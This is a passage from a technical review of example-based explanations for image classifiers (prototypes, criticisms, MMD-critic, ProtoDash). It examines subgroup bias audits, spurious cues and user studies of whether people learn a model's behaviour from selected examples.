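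The usual method is to add prototypes until the gain becomes small. Gurumoorthy and colleagues stopped at 200 for handwritten digits and at 10 for each health questionnaire, because the objective rose only slightly after that. This stopping rule works well for k-medoids on the invented class, because the total distance hardly falls once each group has a prototype.

The same rule can miss the costumed dogs in the other methods. MMD-critic's score rises by 0.109 with the third prototype, 0.021 with the fourth and 0.002 with the fifth. A user who stopped there would have four outdoor dogs and one indoor dog. The first costumed dog comes four picks later and also raises the score by only 0.002. For ProtoDash, the first costumed dog raises the objective by 0.4 per cent. Small gains therefore don't show that every cluster has a prototype, because a small cluster produces a small gain by construction.

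The 2023 paper by Dreyer and colleagues gives the fullest account of what changes with the number of prototypes. For every training image of a class, they calculated how much each neuron in a layer contributed to the class score. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture, which describes the images as several overlapping clouds, each with its own centre, shape and share of the class. The prototypes are the centres, illustrated by the nearest real images. They judged the prototypes by several tests, including these three:

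- For coverage, they pooled eight related species, such as eight kinds of cat, and measured how often the prototypes assigned a new image to the right species.
- For stability, they fitted five prototypes on ten different subsets of the data and measured how similar the results were.
- For faithfulness, they switched off the neurons that the nearest prototype marked as important and measured how far the class score fell.

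As the number of prototypes rose, coverage improved and stability declined. More prototypes hardly changed faithfulness, except that they improved it when only the top 10 per cent of the neurons were switched off. No number is clearly best, and the authors leave choosing it automatically to future work. The coverage test used species as its known groups. Species may be easier to tell apart than kinds of picture within a single class, so the results don't settle how well the method finds those kinds.

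### Remedies and their limits

Weights correct the proportions only among clusters that already have a prototype. After five picks on the invented class, ProtoDash gives the outdoor dogs 77 per cent of the total weight and the indoor dogs 23 per cent, so a reader could conclude that the class has no costumed dogs. The five weights sum to only 0.86, but a reader can't use this shortfall to tell whether a cluster is missing. Because similar images aren't identical, the sum stays below 1 even after the costumed dog is added.

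Another remedy is to cluster the class first and then choose prototypes within each cluster. Every cluster then has a prototype, and a user can report the cluster sizes with little extra work. But the summary depends on the clustering. With two clusters, the costumed dogs in the invented class are equally far from both medoids and join one arbitrarily, so a summary with one prototype per cluster omits them. Georgara and colleagues, who describe a class by several patterns of features, also have to set the number of patterns in advance.

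A mixture model adds information about the shape of each cluster, but it has many parameters to estimate. For 512 neurons, a full covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, while an ImageNet class has about 1,300 training images. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates become unstable with little data, so the method is least reliable for small clusters, which a reader is most likely to miss without it. The extra information did help on average. For one of their networks, the mixture assigned 71 per cent of new images to the right species, compared with 67 per cent for k-means. If one cluster covers two groups of images, the real image nearest its centre can also lie between them.

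The remaining remedy is to rerun the method with other widths, other numbers of prototypes and another embedding, and to keep the clusters that reappear. This exposes results that depend on a single setting, but agreement between runs doesn't show that the clusters are right. For example, when Dreyer and colleagues replaced each neuron's contribution with its plain activation, the prototypes were more stable but much worse at recognizing the species.

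| What describes each image | Network | Stability | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the class score | VGG-16 | 91.7% | 56.4% |
| | ResNet-18 | 90.6% | 66.5% |
| | EfficientNet-B0 | 96.1% | 71.3% |
| Largest activation | VGG-16 | 99.3% | 27.5% |
| | ResNet-18 | 99.2% | 39.5% |
| | EfficientNet-B0 | 99.1% | 36.1% |

With eight species, guessing would give 12.5 per cent coverage. Some of the contributions' advantage may come from how they are calculated, since each is a contribution to a particular class's score and so already contains information about the label. The stability figures are still a reason for caution, because a method that always returns nearly the same prototypes may do so by ignoring what distinguishes the groups.

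Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend repeating an analysis on several data sets, which is a stronger test than changing the settings. For a class of spaniels, one could select prototypes from two sets of photographs, each by different photographers, and see whether the same kinds appear. If they don't, the model may still treat all spaniels alike, and the difference may lie only in the photographs. To find out, one has to run the model on both sets and compare its answers.

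Retraining the model is another way to test a summary. *Why Does It Look There?* (2026) reports training ResNet-50 on handwritten digits more than once, with the images in a different random order each time. The runs produced different sets of prototypes for telling a 7 from a 2. A difference like this may mean that the method is unreliable, but the networks may also have learned to recognize a 7 in different ways, in which case both summaries could be correct.

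## What the examples show about subgroups and outliers

Unlike clusters, which an algorithm finds, subgroups are defined by people, often because they suspect that a classifier treats some people worse than others. Stock and Cisse used prototypes and criticisms to look for this kind of bias in a network trained to label ImageNet photographs.

### The basketball audit

Stock and Cisse studied the class "basketball", whose photographs often include people. They chose the examples with their adversarial method, not MMD-critic, so the prototypes are images that keep their label through ten tiny adversarial changes and the criticisms are images that lose it after the first. They inspected some of each and counted how many showed at least one white person and how many showed at least one Black person. A picture can show both, so a row can add up to more than 100 per cent.

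| Images | At least one white person | At least one Black person |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | about 55% | 53% |
| Prototypes | 44% | about 78% |
| Criticisms | 90% | about 20% |

Stock and Cisse concluded that the network had learned a biased representation of basketball, in which images containing Black people are typical.

They don't report how many images they inspected, only that it was "a reduced subset". The next table gives 95 per cent Wilson confidence intervals for three possible sample sizes, assuming they inspected a random sample of the prototypes and criticisms.

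| Finding | Share in training images | If 20 images | If 50 images | If 200 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White people in 44% of prototypes | 55% | 25–65% | 31–58% | 37–51% |
| Black people in 78% of prototypes | 53% | 56–91% | 65–87% | 72–83% |
| White people in 90% of criticisms | 55% | 70–97% | 79–96% | 85–93% |
| Black people in 20% of criticisms | 53% | 8–42% | 11–33% | 15–26% |

Even with only 20 images of each kind, three of the four differences would be unlikely to arise by chance. The fourth, the shortage of white people among the prototypes, could be due to chance even with 50 images. The sample may also have been smaller than 20, since 78 and 44 per cent match seven and four out of nine after rounding, and 90 and 20 per cent match nine and two out of ten. With nine prototypes, the interval for 78 per cent runs from 45 to 94, which includes the training share. The two findings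 about criticisms would hold even with ten images, though the one about Black people would only just do so.

The comparison has another weakness. The 55 and 53 per cent describe training images, but the basketball examples that Stock and Cisse display are test images. If they also used test images for their count, differences between the two sets may explain part of the gap.

The percentages also don't establish that the network uses skin colour. Perhaps more of the pictures with Black players show professional games, with numbered jerseys and a polished floor, and the network is most confident about those. To check, Stock and Cisse collected pairs of similar photographs from the internet whose main visible difference was the people's skin colour. The network gave the label "basketball" to every picture with a Black person and other labels to the similar pictures. This is better evidence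 than the percentages because it comes from the network's labels for new pictures. But the paper doesn't report how many pairs they tried, and two photographs of different people always differ in more than skin colour.

They also ranked the regions of one correctly labelled photograph by importance. The paper's text lists the jersey and the player's skin colour as the most important regions, but the caption lists the writing on the jersey and then the ball. If the caption is right, this picture is not evidence that the network uses skin colour.

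Stock and Cisse suggest that Black people may be more common in the basketball pictures than in other classes. Suppose that Black people appear in 53 per cent of basketball pictures and 5 per cent of all others, and white people in 55 and 40 per cent (the figures for the other classes are invented). Seeing a Black person would then multiply the odds of "basketball" by about 11, and seeing a white person by about 1.4. A network can therefore learn to rely on skin colour even when the class itself is balanced. Prototypes of basketball alone can't show the cause, because it depends on the other classes.

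Stock and Cisse found two similar patterns but give no numbers for them. The network very often labelled pictures of Asian people in red clothes "ping-pong ball", and it often labelled street lamps against a blue sky "traffic light". They focused on race because people can easily spot it, and they suspect that the network has many other biases. If it had relied on the wooden floor, the same prototypes might have contained the evidence, but nobody counted how many of them showed one.

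### Accuracy for each subgroup

The basketball percentages aren't error rates. White people appear in 90 per cent of the criticisms, but this doesn't mean that the network often mislabels white players, because a criticism in this audit may well be a picture that the network labels correctly until someone alters it. Finding out how often it mislabels them would require counting its errors on all the basketball pictures with white players.

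The next table adds two imaginary classifiers to MMD-critic's summary of the invented class, with eight prototypes and one criticism.

| Group | Images | Place in the summary | Correct, classifier 1 | Correct, classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor | 70 | six prototypes | 70 | 70 |
| Indoor | 25 | two prototypes | 15 | 20 |
| Costumed | 5 | first criticism | 5 | 0 |

Both classifiers label about 90 of the 100 images correctly. The first labels all the costumed dogs correctly, although they appear as a criticism, but mislabels 40 per cent of the indoor dogs, which appear as prototypes. The second mislabels every costumed dog. If the embedding comes from another network, the prototypes and criticisms are the same for both classifiers.

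Running each classifier on the selected images helps somewhat. The second classifier would mislabel the costumed dog, which would alert the reader. But if the first classifier's errors are unrelated to which indoor dogs MMD-critic picked, there is a 35 per cent chance that it labels both correctly and the reader sees no errors.

People may still take a prototype as a sign of good performance. *EUCA* (2021), a study of how people without technical training use explanations, quotes a participant considering whether a health program might be biased. Seeing a typical case similar to themselves would make this person "less worried about it not performing well with my group". In the invented class, the owner of an indoor dog would be wrong to be reassured in this way by the first classifier's summary. Most of the study's participants didn't think of using typical examples to look for bias, and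 some wanted to see rare cases with severe consequences instead.

Reporting accuracy by subgroup shows directly whether a classifier performs worse for some groups, provided that someone chooses the right subgroups. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) describe a 2018 audit of commercial facial recognition by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. The systems made more mistakes on women with dark skin than on men with light skin, and the gap was as large as 34 percentage points. Separate comparisons by gender and by skin colour would not have revealed that gap.

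### Subgroups nobody recorded

The subgroup that matters often has no label. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that had learned to recognize conditions in chest X-rays, including pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert as treatment. The radiologist then marked which of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain.

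The researchers measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the network gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it. The AUC was 0.87 for all collapsed lungs, 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The network did much worse on patients without a drain, who most needed a diagnosis because an untreated collapsed lung can kill, whereas a treated one is usually harmless.

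The three AUCs are not quite consistent. The paper reports that 80 per cent of the collapsed lungs had drains, so if every comparison used the same healthy patients, the overall AUC would be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91. The comparisons probably used different patients, but the gap of 0.17 between the groups is still large.

Nobody ran a prototype method on these X-rays, but we can estimate what it would select. If the embedding captures drains, a method that matches the make-up of the class would pick about eight lungs with drains and two without. These examples would correctly show untreated lungs as a normal part of the class, but they would give the reader no reason to suspect that the network often misses them. The drains in the other eight might make a doctor suspicious, but only one who thought about how the network could misuse them.

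A small subgroup can also be harder to classify simply because its cases are subtle. On hip X-rays, another network detected 98.1 per cent of 643 fractures, but only 90 per cent of the 38 subtle ones. The AUC of 0.994 for the whole task did not reveal this difference.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried to find failing groups automatically. They applied k-means to the network's internal features for the cases of one class and compared the error rates of the clusters. On the chest X-rays, drains appeared in 17 per cent of the images in the high-error cluster and 84 per cent of those in the low-error cluster. On X-rays of bones and joints, the clusters hardly separated the known subgroups. Metal implants, for example, appeared in 29 per cent of one cluster and 26 per cent of the other, although the network did much better on them than on the class as a whole.

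*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that such clustering can fail because training teaches a network to ignore differences that don't matter for the label, such as how an X-ray machine renders an image. If those differences cause errors on some images, the embedding may no longer contain the information needed to group them. The same paper notes that searching for outliers finds obvious oddities but struggles to detect subtle changes in how images were taken. Recorded attributes don't solve the problem either. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that failures in medical imaging don't always follow the attributes available to developers.

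These searches start from the model's errors, unlike a prototype summary, but both end with a person looking at a set of images and trying to say what they have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) tested people on this step. People formed different hypotheses from the same images, and when a description fitted most of the images, the model didn't necessarily do badly on all images of that description. For example, someone who sees five mislabelled dogs in costumes may blame the costumes when the classifier fails only on costumes with hoods. One can check by collecting more images of dogs in costumes, with and without hoods, and counting the errors in each group.

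### Cues nobody suspects

A spurious cue, like the chest drain, accompanies a label in the training data but has nothing to do with the label's meaning. In the X-ray study, a radiologist recognized the drain as a problem, but cues that people aren't looking for are harder to notice.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee arthritis and recognize dog breeds, and planted a cue (a hospital tag, a stripe or a blurred background) in the training images of one class. Then they added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They called a network spurious if more than 85 per cent of those images switched to the class with the cue, and normal if fewer than 10 per cent did.

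They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed network for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some of the participants knew which cues to look out for. One kind of explanation consisted of the real training images that most influenced a particular prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

| What people saw | Not warned: normal network | Not warned: spurious network | Warned: normal network | Warned: spurious network |
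|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Heat maps of important pixels | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

With the training images, the median was 3 for every network, with or without a warning. People who saw these images without a warning were more reserved than people who saw only the predictions, but equally reserved about the normal and the spurious network. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people who weren't warned didn't conclusively reject a spurious network with any of the methods, and that people who were warned did so only with the concept scores.

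They explain why influential images fail to reveal that a network relies on the hospital tag. A user would have to look up the influential training images for a tagged image and notice that they have tags too, but someone who doesn't suspect the tag has no reason to pick a tagged image. They also warn that these examples can give false confidence. If every tagged training image belongs to one class, a network that relies on the tag will be most influenced by images of the right class, which looks like a good sign.

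Prototypes don't depend on a choice of test image, so they might be better at revealing a visible cue. If the hospital tag is on every X-ray of one age group, it is also on every prototype for that group, and an attentive reader will see it. A slightly blurred background would be easier to miss. But if the method compares pixels, the tags show only that the data contain the cue, not that the network relies on it. Adebayo and colleagues didn't test prototypes, so we don't know how often people would notice the tag.

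Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that influential examples do carry information about spurious cues, even if people can't see it. For each planted cue, they used simple images of shapes to train 100 networks that relied on the cue and 100 that didn't. They then trained a separate program to tell from a single explanation which kind of network had produced it, and tested it on networks it hadn't seen. By guessing, it would have been right half the time. With influential examples, it was right 80 to 89 per cent of the time on one collection of images, depending on the cue, and 68 to 87 per cent on the other. It did better than chance even on images that had no cue and belonged to a class without one.

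This shows that the examples do contain useful information. But the program doesn't help someone who has a single network and doesn't know the cue, because it learned from 140 networks that the researchers had already sorted by their reliance on that cue.

Newer methods generate pictures instead of selecting them. *DEXTER* (2025) creates images that strongly activate a network's features. For "dog sled", none of the five most important features included a sled. That suggests a spurious cue more clearly than ordinary photographs of sleds, dogs and snow could. In the paper's user study, 100 people judged how well the pictures matched what the classifier attended to, but they did not have to discover a cue they didn't know about.

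### Who appears as typical

Popoola and Sheppard warn that prototypes drawn mostly from the majority may not be informative or relatable for people in a minority. They give no data, but such a selection can arise even when the minority is well represented in every cluster.

Suppose the clinic has 1,000 mole photographs, in ten clusters of 100 grouped by mole shape. Each cluster has 90 photographs of light-skinned patients and 10 of dark-skinned patients. Two photographs in the same cluster have similarity 0.8 if the skin colour is the same and 0.7 if it differs, and photographs from different clusters have similarity 0. A light-skinned patient's photograph has an average similarity of 0.792 to its own cluster, and a dark-skinned patient's has 0.712.

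Dark-skinned patients appear in 10 per cent of the photographs, so ten photographs drawn at random would include none of them about 35 per cent of the time. With ten prototypes, k-medoids and MMD-critic always leave them out, because both select one photograph from each cluster, and in each cluster a light-skinned patient is slightly more central.

MMD-critic's first ten criticisms are all dark-skinned patients. With the ten light-skinned prototypes, the witness function is 0.0012 for the dark-skinned patients and −0.0008 for the remaining light-skinned ones, so the dark-skinned patients have the larger absolute value. The diversity term doesn't penalize choosing one from each cluster, because patients from different clusters don't resemble one another. The reader sees ten light-skinned patients marked as typical and ten dark-skinned patients marked as atypical, although nothing is unusual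 about the dark-skinned patients' moles.

A group that appears only among the criticisms is at least visible, and a doctor might decide to check the classifier's accuracy on those patients. But the label "atypical" can easily suggest that the patients are abnormal, when it only means that they are unlike the chosen prototypes according to a similarity measure. Criticisms can also come from a majority group, although *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* describes them as "minority data points". White people appeared in more than half of the basketball training images and in an even larger share of the criticisms.

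Showing a single example from a group carries a different risk. *Fairness in representation* (2019) models stereotyping as a distortion of distances, in which one exemplar makes the other members of its group seem more like it than they are. If a summary contained one dark-skinned patient with a ragged mole, a reader might similarly come to associate ragged moles with dark skin. The model describes how such a distortion could work, but it is a guess that prototypes cause it in readers.

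### Selecting under quotas

One remedy is for the user to fix in advance how many prototypes come from each group. *Fair k-Center Clustering for Data Summarization* (Kleindessner, Awasthi and Morgenstern, 2019) does this for k-center, which resembles k-medoids but minimizes the largest distance from any case to its nearest prototype instead of the total distance. The paper's algorithm finds an approximate solution in time proportional to the number of cases and prototypes, and with few groups its approximation guarantee is only a constant factor weaker than without quotas. *How to Solve Fair k-Center in Massive Data Models* (2020) extends the approach to collections too large for one computer's memory. The 2020 paper also cites earlier evidence that common summarization algorithms are biased by gender, race and age.

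In the clinic example, where distance is again 1 minus similarity, a quota has little effect on either objective. Replacing one light-skinned prototype with a dark-skinned patient from the same cluster raises the k-medoids total from 208 to 216, about 4 per cent. The k-center objective does not change, because the farthest member of the cluster is at distance 0.3 from either patient.

However, k-center handles outliers badly. If the invented class also contains the mislabelled cat, three prototypes always leave something at distance 1 from its nearest prototype. By the k-center measure, leaving out the cat is then as bad as leaving out the 70 outdoor dogs. A quota for a recorded attribute doesn't fix this, since the cat and the dogs may well have the same value.

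The user also has to decide what the quotas should be. Including one dark-skinned patient among the ten prototypes would match the proportion in the clinic's records, but one picture can hardly convey how moles look on dark skin. Including five would convey this better, but would mislead readers who assumed the prototypes reflected the clinic's mix of patients, so the summary would have to state the real shares. Either quota requires a record of every patient's skin colour. If the clinic wanted every combination of two skin colours, two sexes and three age bands, it would need at least twelve prototypes, but it has only ten.

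## Whether people learn more from the examples

The fourth premise in reasoning from a summary to a model is that people who see well-chosen examples correctly infer how the model behaves. Only experiments with people can test this premise. In the best-known experiments, people look at a summary of several groups, then assign a new example to one of them.

### Sorting recipes

Kim and colleagues tested the Bayesian Case Model on recipes. Each of 24 people sorted 16 recipes into one of four to six clusters, for 384 answers in total. People saw only a recipe's ingredients, without its name or instructions. For eight of the recipes, they saw the ingredients of a prototype for each cluster. For the other eight, they saw an equally long list of each cluster's top ingredients according to LDA. Half of the people started with the prototypes and half with the lists.

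Participants sorted 85.9 per cent of the recipes correctly with the prototypes and 71.3 per cent with the lists, or about one more correct answer in every eight. If all 384 answers were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. The answers weren't independent, because each person gave 16 of them, but everyone used both formats, so differences in general skill should largely cancel out and the gap is probably real.

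The comparison was also fair to LDA. The researchers reran LDA from different starting points until its clusters were recognizable, and two people labelled the recipes by hand. Their labels agreed with both models on every recipe, so the two formats described the same clusters.

However, the participants saw the prototypes without the subspaces, although the paper claims that both help people. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether marking beer, chili powder and tomato as important would have helped. It also had no condition with a randomly chosen recipe from each cluster. Any real chili recipe has ingredients that go together, so a random one might have worked as well as the prototype.

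### Sorting photographs

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo included random examples in their pilot study of MMD-critic. Each question showed six groups of one kind of animal, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and a new photograph from one of the groups. Four men each answered 21 questions, the first three for practice. They saw four kinds of display, in an order that varied from man to man. Three had the same number of images, and the fourth had 100 images per species.

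| What people saw | Accuracy (standard deviation) | Minutes per question (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% (20) | 1.37 (0.80) |
| Prototypes only | 75% (41) | 1.04 (0.28) |
| Random images | 55% (38) | 1.31 (0.59) |
| 100 images per species | 56% (33) | 1.86 (0.67) |

The men did much better with selected images than with random ones, and seeing a hundred images per species helped no more than seeing a few random ones. But the samples are very small. If the 18 scored questions were spread over the four displays, each accuracy is based on about 18 answers in total, and the advantage of adding criticisms is about two answers.

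The spreads are also strange. If 41 is the standard deviation among the four men, one of them must have been right at most 14 per cent of the time with prototypes only, which is worse than guessing. Jitkrittum lists the "3-4 human subjects" among his questions about the paper, and a chart he reproduces from Kim's slides shows three subjects.

The paper's definition of interpretability requires efficiency as well as accuracy. Criticisms may have raised accuracy, but the men took about a third longer with them than with prototypes alone. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo called the study preliminary and planned a larger one. One of the paper's referees nevertheless wrote that people found the task "significantly easier" with prototypes and criticisms, although the paper reports no significance test.

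Stock and Cisse ran a much larger experiment with crowd workers. Each question showed six images from each of six ImageNet classes, plus a new image from one of those classes, so a random guess at its class would be right 17 per cent of the time. The six images for each class were either all prototypes or three prototypes and three criticisms. After dropping answers that took less than 20 seconds or more than three minutes, the researchers had 1,600 answers, about 230 for each of seven conditions.

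| How the images were chosen | Six prototypes | Three prototypes, three criticisms | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial steps | 55.02% | 57.06% | +2.04 |
| MMD-critic | 53.18% | 50.64% | −2.54 |
| Classifier's confidence | 52.44% | 49.36% | −3.08 |

Six random images gave 49.80 per cent accuracy. The paper's text says that adding criticisms "always helps", but in its table criticisms raised accuracy only with adversarial selection and lowered it with the other two methods.

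None of these differences is statistically significant. The paper reports a "Std" of about 3.2 points for each condition, which matches the standard error of a percentage based on about 230 answers. The difference between two conditions then has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so even the 7.7-point difference between the best and worst conditions is less than two standard errors. If all seven conditions were equally good, sampling error alone would produce at least as much variation among them in about six studies out of ten. So the experiment doesn't establish that adversarial selection beats MMD-critic, or that any of the methods beats random images. Detecting a true difference of 5 points four times out of five would take about 1,570 answers per condition, nearly as many as the whole study collected.

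In both experiments, the criticisms replaced other images, so the question was whether a criticism helps people more than another prototype. The sorting task makes this hard to detect because the new images are drawn at random and most are ordinary. In the invented class, only five questions in a hundred would involve a costumed dog. If seeing one as a criticism raised accuracy on those five from 17 to 100 per cent, overall accuracy would rise by only about 4 points, even if losing a prototype didn't reduce accuracy on the other 95. A better test would ask about common and rare kinds of image equally often and report the accuracy for each separately.

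### Whose answer counts as right

In both photograph experiments, an answer was right if it matched the image's label in the data. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo's definition requires people to predict a method's results, but no classifier labelled the images in their task. In Stock and Cisse's experiment, the classifier influenced which images people saw in some conditions, but did not determine the right answers.

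Someone can therefore sort perfectly and still be wrong about the model. The lawn classifier recognizes spaniels by the lawns they stand on, but a person might learn from its summary to recognize them by their ears. This person will sort new spaniels correctly but wrongly expect the classifier to recognize a spaniel on a carpet.

The recipe study is a partial exception. Its hand-made labels agreed with both models on every recipe, so sorting a recipe correctly also meant predicting both models' output. But that agreement suggests the recipes were easy to tell apart, and someone who cooks could probably sort them without learning anything about either model.

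Scoring people against the model's answers instead of the labels doesn't by itself show whether they learned from the summary. The ear classifier labels 95 of the 100 spaniels in the invented class correctly, so a person who knows what spaniels look like could predict 95 per cent of its answers for that class without seeing any summary. A useful test needs enough pictures on which the model's answer differs from the label.

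Studies of newer prototype methods don't always test what people learn about the model either. In the study of *ProDG* (2026), which generates prototypes instead of selecting them, participants rated how similar a prototype looked to an image and how well the prototypes fitted together. They also chose which of two explanations matched an image better, one built from the class names most relevant to the network and the other from random classes. People can choose correctly if the prototypes look like the image, regardless of what the network used to classify it.

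### Catching a model's mistakes

Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested whether examples help people notice that a model is wrong. They showed 98 people handwritten digits in Kannada, a southern Indian script that was new to them. Each person saw 36 digits labeled by a neural network, and half of the labels were wrong. Next to each digit were three training images with the same label.

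One group saw the digit's nearest neighbours according to the network. The other saw the images closest to the typical image of the class in the regions most important to the network. In the paper's formula, the new digit affects this second selection only through its predicted label, so every digit the network labels 4 would come with the same three 4s, which are in effect prototypes of the class.

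| Result | Nearest neighbours | Typical images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements of the network's label | 65% | 70% |
| Rating of wrong labels (5 = correct) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Rating of right labels (5 = correct) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Seconds per digit | 15.7 | 12.9 |

The typical images seem to have helped, probably because they made the network's mistakes easier to notice. If the network mistakes an odd-looking 6 for a 7, the nearest 7s are the ones that look most like a 6, so they make the mistake seem reasonable, whereas typical 7s make it look wrong. Ratings of correct labels hardly differed, although typical images could have been expected to make unusual but correctly labelled digits look wrong too.

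The gain was small, about two digits in 36. The reported averages and spreads give a 95 per cent interval from almost nothing to nearly ten percentage points. The experiment also lacked groups shown random examples or no examples, so it doesn't show how much either selection helped.

People knew which label the network had given, so they only had to decide whether the digit looked like the three examples. This is the sorting task with one group instead of six. A page of printed Kannada digits might have helped them just as much, though it contains no information about the network. But users often want to catch mistakes, and knowing what the labelled class looks like may be enough for that.

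### Learning where a model fails

A person who understands a model should also know which cases it will get wrong. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tried to teach this with examples. They gave 150 crowd workers, in three groups of 50, questions about Wikipedia passages. The workers could answer each question themselves or let an AI answer it.

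The researchers simulated the AI because they found that a leading question-answering model tended to fail in only a few small areas, which would have made it hard to check what people had learned. They divided the questions into 11 topics, such as football or music, and made the simulated AI always right on some topics and always wrong on the others.

Their method for choosing examples resembles set cover. It draws a ball around each example and requires that the same party, either the person or the AI, is the better choice for every question in the ball. At each step, it adds the ball that most reduces the errors of an imagined learner. This greedy search is guaranteed to achieve at least 63 per cent of the largest possible reduction, but only if people apply what they learn from an example to exactly the questions in its ball. Unlike MMD-critic, the method chooses examples based on the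 model's mistakes.

During the teaching phase, workers in the first group answered nine chosen questions. After each one, they saw the correct answer, the AI's answer, two contrasting questions that marked the edge of the ball, and the ball's most characteristic words. Then they wrote down a lesson. A second group learned from examples chosen with LIME, a method that estimates which parts of a case influenced a prediction. The third group had no teaching, but only they could see the AI's answers during the test. The AI was wrong on eight of the 15 test questions. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how many words an answer shares with the correct one.

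| Result | Chosen examples | LIME examples | No teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions people answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions people left to the AI | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |
| People who wrote the right lessons | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | – |

The workers who learned from the chosen examples did about as well overall as those who could see the AI's answers. They were better at recognizing questions they could answer themselves, but they also left the AI more questions that it got wrong. To explain this difference, Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the untaught workers may have pressed the AI's button when its answer matched their own, because that took less effort than selecting the answer themselves.

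The lessons people wrote are the most direct evidence on the fourth premise. The right lesson always had the form "the AI is good (or bad) at this topic", and half of the first group found it. Another 14 people wrote lessons that were too broad or too narrow, or that concerned the type of question. For example, one person wrote that the AI is good at "people" when the topic was musicians. The remaining 11 wrote something irrelevant. So half of the people drew the wrong conclusions, even though the examples were chosen to teach the model's errors, feedback followed each one, and 11 short sentences describe the model completely. A real classifier is harder to describe, and prototypes usually come without feedback.

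People who wrote the right lessons scored 62.8, and the others scored 53.5. The lessons may have helped, but careful workers probably both write better lessons and answer more questions correctly.

### How far people generalize

Whether people draw the wrong lesson from examples may depend on how they think the examples were chosen. In *What Makes a Good Example?*, Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026) asked 24 adults to pick one, two or three examples to teach someone an invented species. The members of each species ranged gradually from one creature to another, so each species had a clear middle and two ends.

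When choosing one example, people most often picked the middle, at 26 per cent, and each end got 12.5 per cent. With two examples they most often picked the two ends, and with three, both ends and the middle. Their choices fitted best with the k-medoids objective, either alone or with a bonus for variety. Picking the most typical members separately fitted worse.

If people also expect others to choose examples this way, they may take a summary to show the full range of a class. MMD-critic's first three prototypes for the invented class are two outdoor dogs and an indoor one, so a reader with that expectation would conclude that the class contains nothing more unusual than an indoor dog. This is a guess, because Qiu and colleagues studied how people choose examples, not what others learn from them.

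According to *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026), people who learned categories from examples classified the prototypes most accurately, including prototypes they hadn't seen before, and made more mistakes the further a case was from its prototype. This suggests that someone who has seen only the prototypes of a class is likely to be least accurate on the unusual cases that criticisms are meant to cover.

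### Feeling that one understands

People's own reports of whether the examples helped can be misleading, though they are much easier to collect than test results. In the recipe study, people did better with prototypes but didn't prefer them. Kim and colleagues concluded that people had no insight into their better performance, which is understandable because the difference was one recipe in eight. Ford and Keane's participants were better at judging the network's labels with typical images, but didn't find those images more helpful or trust the network more. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), which develops a questionnaire about how predictable a system seems, reviews earlier studies and also finds that people's impressions needn't match the objective benefit.

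Examples can also improve people's impressions of a classifier when they shouldn't. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, studied 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website where people draw something and a program tries to recognize it. Some users saw typical training drawings of the thing they had meant to draw, and others saw similar drawings of other things. When the program had failed to recognize their drawing, users who saw the typical drawings felt they understood the program better and rated it as more capable. The similar drawings of other things didn't always improve opinions, possibly because they sometimes exposed the program's limitations.

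The typical drawings may well have taught users something, but the study measured only how much users felt they understood. Their higher opinion of a program that had just failed is a warning sign. That opinion might be justified if the drawing was bad, but prototypes of a class look just as convincing when the program is at fault.

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that explanations by example often made people rely more on an AI's predictions, even when those were wrong. Other kinds of explanation can do the same. Stock and Cisse showed five people each adversarial image and asked whether the network's label was relevant to it. At least four of the five agreed with the label for 22 per cent of the images. When people saw only the parts of the image that had most influenced the network, the figure rose to 31 per cent. Stock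 and Cisse count this as a success because the explanations made the network's answers more understandable. But hiding the rest of the image could equally have persuaded people to accept wrong labels.

### Predicting what a model will do

The more direct test is forward simulation, in which people try to predict the model's answer. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes a careful version. Participants looked at graphs of data over time, with a heat map marking the important parts, and predicted whether an AI would assign each graph to class A or class B. They practised on 20 graphs, seeing the AI's actual answer after each, and then predicted 20 more without feedback. The groups differed only in how accurate the heat maps were. The classes had no familiar meaning, so people couldn't predict the AI's answer just by naming the correct label, as they can with photographs of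 dogs. The same design could be used with prototypes and criticisms in place of heat maps.

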